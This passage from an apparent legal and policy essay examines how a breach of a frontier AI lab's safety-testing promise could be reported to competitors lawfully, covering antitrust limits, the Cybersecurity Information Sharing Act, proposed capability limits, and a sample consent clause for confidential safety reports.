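Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Competing labs can thus consent in advance to exchanging sensitive information.

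The agreement is for companies that choose to share information, not for employees who reveal what their company would rather hide. The skipped test in the evaluator's report also doesn't clearly fit any of those categories. The Forum is neither an official nor an attorney, so sending it the memo without Lab A's consent would be unprotected.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common protocols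 for reporting incidents. Such a protocol might not cover broken promises, but the founders could include insiders' reports in the new body's rules before it opens.

Members of an industry body may prefer not to know about each other's failures. If Lab B exposes Lab A this year, Lab A can expose Lab B next year, and both would look worse to customers. The members would also control the body's budget. Such a body is therefore better suited to sharing a new method of attack, which threatens every member, than to judging one of them.

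#### A sealed lawsuit

Lab B can sometimes obtain the evidence through a lawsuit instead of a leak. If Lab A broke a contract with Lab B, Lab B can sue for breach. If Lab A falsely advertised that it tests every model, Lab B can sue as a competitor over the sales it lost, under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising. Lab B could then demand Lab A's test records in discovery.

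A judge can allow only outside lawyers and experts to see the most sensitive records, so Lab B's managers would learn the outcome of the case without learning how Lab A trains its models.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and Lab B must show more than a broken promise to win a false advertising case. Restrictions on access can also fail. During Apple's patent case against Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers sent the company a report that still contained some terms of Apple's confidential licences. A judge later made the law firm pay Apple's and Nokia's resulting costs, but the information had already spread among Samsung's staff.

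### Antitrust limits on what the labs do next

Even if Lab B learns about the breach lawfully, the labs' response can break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing information with a competitor can help prove such an agreement, and the exchange itself can be unlawful if it harms competition. The risk is higher when the market has few companies or when the information concerns prices or future plans.

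Antitrust risk is another reason to remove details of Lab A's launch date and spare computing power from the report. Either would help the labs coordinate their releases. Knowing that Lab A skipped a test is much less useful for that purpose, so a notice that discloses only the breach carries a lower risk.

An agreement to compete less may be illegal even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers banned competitive bidding because they thought low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. The labs would also take a legal risk by punishing Lab A together. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and ran their own tribunals to enforce the boycott. The Court held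 that this was illegal even if the copying was too. If several labs agreed to cut Lab A off from a shared service until it ran the test, Lab A could cite that case.

#### The 2026 dispute about an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators in 2026 for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as a way to protect the largest companies from competition, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety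 talks that would not need an exemption.

Others want a narrower change. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The labs can't rely on these measures until they become law.

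In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles were enough for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

That question is much harder than the one facing Lab A and Lab B. An agreement to delay products directly limits what customers can buy, whereas a notice that Lab A skipped a test leaves every lab free to decide what to do. Miller's view is therefore more convincing for breach notices than for a joint slowdown. Labs that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter does not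 stop a private company from suing.

#### The model of cyber-threat sharing

One example of a narrow exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange technical signs of a cyberattack, and ways to defend against one, without breaking antitrust law. It also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. A company that sends such information to the federal government doesn't lose trade secret protection for it.

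The Act might cover a warning from Lab A that attackers had found a way into the software both labs use. It wouldn't cover a report about the skipped test, because a skipped test isn't a sign of an attack. The Act protects companies that share information they are entitled to share, rather than employees who take it from them.

The Act was temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with only a short extension. A company must therefore check that the protections are in force on the day it shares anything. An AI law with a similar expiry date could leave labs unsure whether the reports they can lawfully share this year would still be lawful to share next year.

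### Reporting breaches of a capability limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a much more ambitious shared safety commitment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a lab did not comply.

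OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Four days later Kaplan welcomed the idea of working together on such measures but listed drawbacks to using perplexity. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. It is also easy to game, and could push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

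These limits would be harder to police than the promise to run a test, because the evidence of a breach would be a trade secret. Suppose Lab A's unreleased model exceeds a limit before Lab A has the required safeguards. Lab B could infer roughly how good the model is from a report of the breach, even if the report left out the exact score. Redaction can't prevent that, so the labs should expressly consent to such reports in any agreement on limits.

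The proposal could also leave insiders with no violation to report. If Lab A stayed below the perplexity limit but made its model far more capable through reinforcement learning, it would not have broken the agreement. An evaluator who thought this was dangerous would need a different measure, or a law that protects warnings about dangers that break no law.

In Pachocki's version, each lab would adopt the common limits individually. Separate promises carry less antitrust risk than a joint agreement, though a court could still infer an agreement from the labs' discussions. But without a contract between them, one lab can't sue another for breach of contract if it breaks its promise. A large developer could give its promise legal force by putting the limit in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

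#### Interviews as a source of evidence

Proposals for AI treaties offer some ideas about who could check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to study how countries could confirm that others were following rules on large-scale AI. It describes six layers of verification. Three use technology, such as security features in chips or devices that monitor them, and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

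Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, whereas the technical layers need more research. They mean narrow programmes that keep reports out of public view. How well these would work is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the violator. Interviews might expose inconsistencies, but only if the people hiding the violation can't lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, although governments or employers could abuse them.

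Routine interviews could also make it harder for Lab A to guess who reported the skipped test. If an inspector interviews staff on a fixed schedule and asks everyone who worked on the release whether the test was finished beforehand, an honest answer doesn't single anyone out.

An inspector from a government agency would also be an official, so the federal immunity could cover answers that report a suspected violation of law. A private inspector would need Lab A's consent. The proposals are for agreements between countries, which can give inspectors powers. Competing companies usually lack those powers, so Lab A could refuse to renew a private inspector's contract.

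### A consent clause for shared commitments

The labs could combine an auditor's access with an insider's knowledge by appointing an outside reviewer and agreeing in advance to let their staff report to it. The core of the agreement could be:

> Each Developer consents to its current and former employees and contractors sending a Safety Report to the Reviewer, despite any confidentiality agreement. A Safety Report states that a Developer has broken a commitment listed in Schedule A. It may include the Developer's confidential information only if the reporter reasonably believes that the Reviewer needs it. The Reviewer must keep the report and the reporter's identity confidential, and may tell the other Developers only which commitment the report concerns, whether the Developer broke it and whether it has corrected the breach. Each Developer must decide independently how to respond, and may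 not discuss its response with the others. No Developer may sue or penalise anyone for a Safety Report, or try to identify the reporter. A Developer may withdraw its consent on 90 days' notice, but withdrawal does not affect reports about earlier events. Nothing in this clause limits a person's right to consult an attorney or report to a public authority.

Each lab should copy the clause into its NDAs, because the evaluator isn't a party to the agreement between the labs and might otherwise be unable to enforce the clause. The confidentiality duty in the third paragraph protects the trade secret status of Lab A's information. The fourth paragraph reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it, so the labs should have antitrust lawyers review the whole arrangement.

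Suppose the promised test is item 3 in Schedule A. The evaluator sends the reviewer the one-sentence report and the memo page that records the skipped test, after covering the computing power and the launch date. The reviewer asks Lab A for a dated record of the test, and Lab A can't produce one. Lab B then receives this notice:

> Lab A released its current model without completing the test in item 3 of Schedule A. It has not yet corrected the breach.

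Lab B now has a confirmed finding instead of a rumour, but it has none of Lab A's training details. It can decide whether to keep running the test, complain to an authority or sue.

The reviewer could also handle a dispute that the one-sentence report can't settle. If Lab A replied that it had tested an earlier version and made only trivial changes, the evaluator could explain the changes to the reviewer in confidence. Lab B would learn the reviewer's conclusion but not the changes.

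The clause wouldn't protect everything the evaluator might do. If they sent all 12 pages, Lab A could sue over the pages with the training settings, arguing that nobody reasonably needed those to check whether a test took place. The clause wouldn't cover a call to the friend at Lab B at all, because the friend isn't the reviewer.

Lab A could also leave the agreement before it broke the promise. If it gave notice on 1 March, its consent would end on 30 May. The evaluator could not use the clause to report a test that Lab A skipped in June, and would have to report it to an attorney or the Attorney General instead. But if the agreement required Lab A to send its notice to every member, Lab B would have known since March that it could no longer rely on Lab A's promise.
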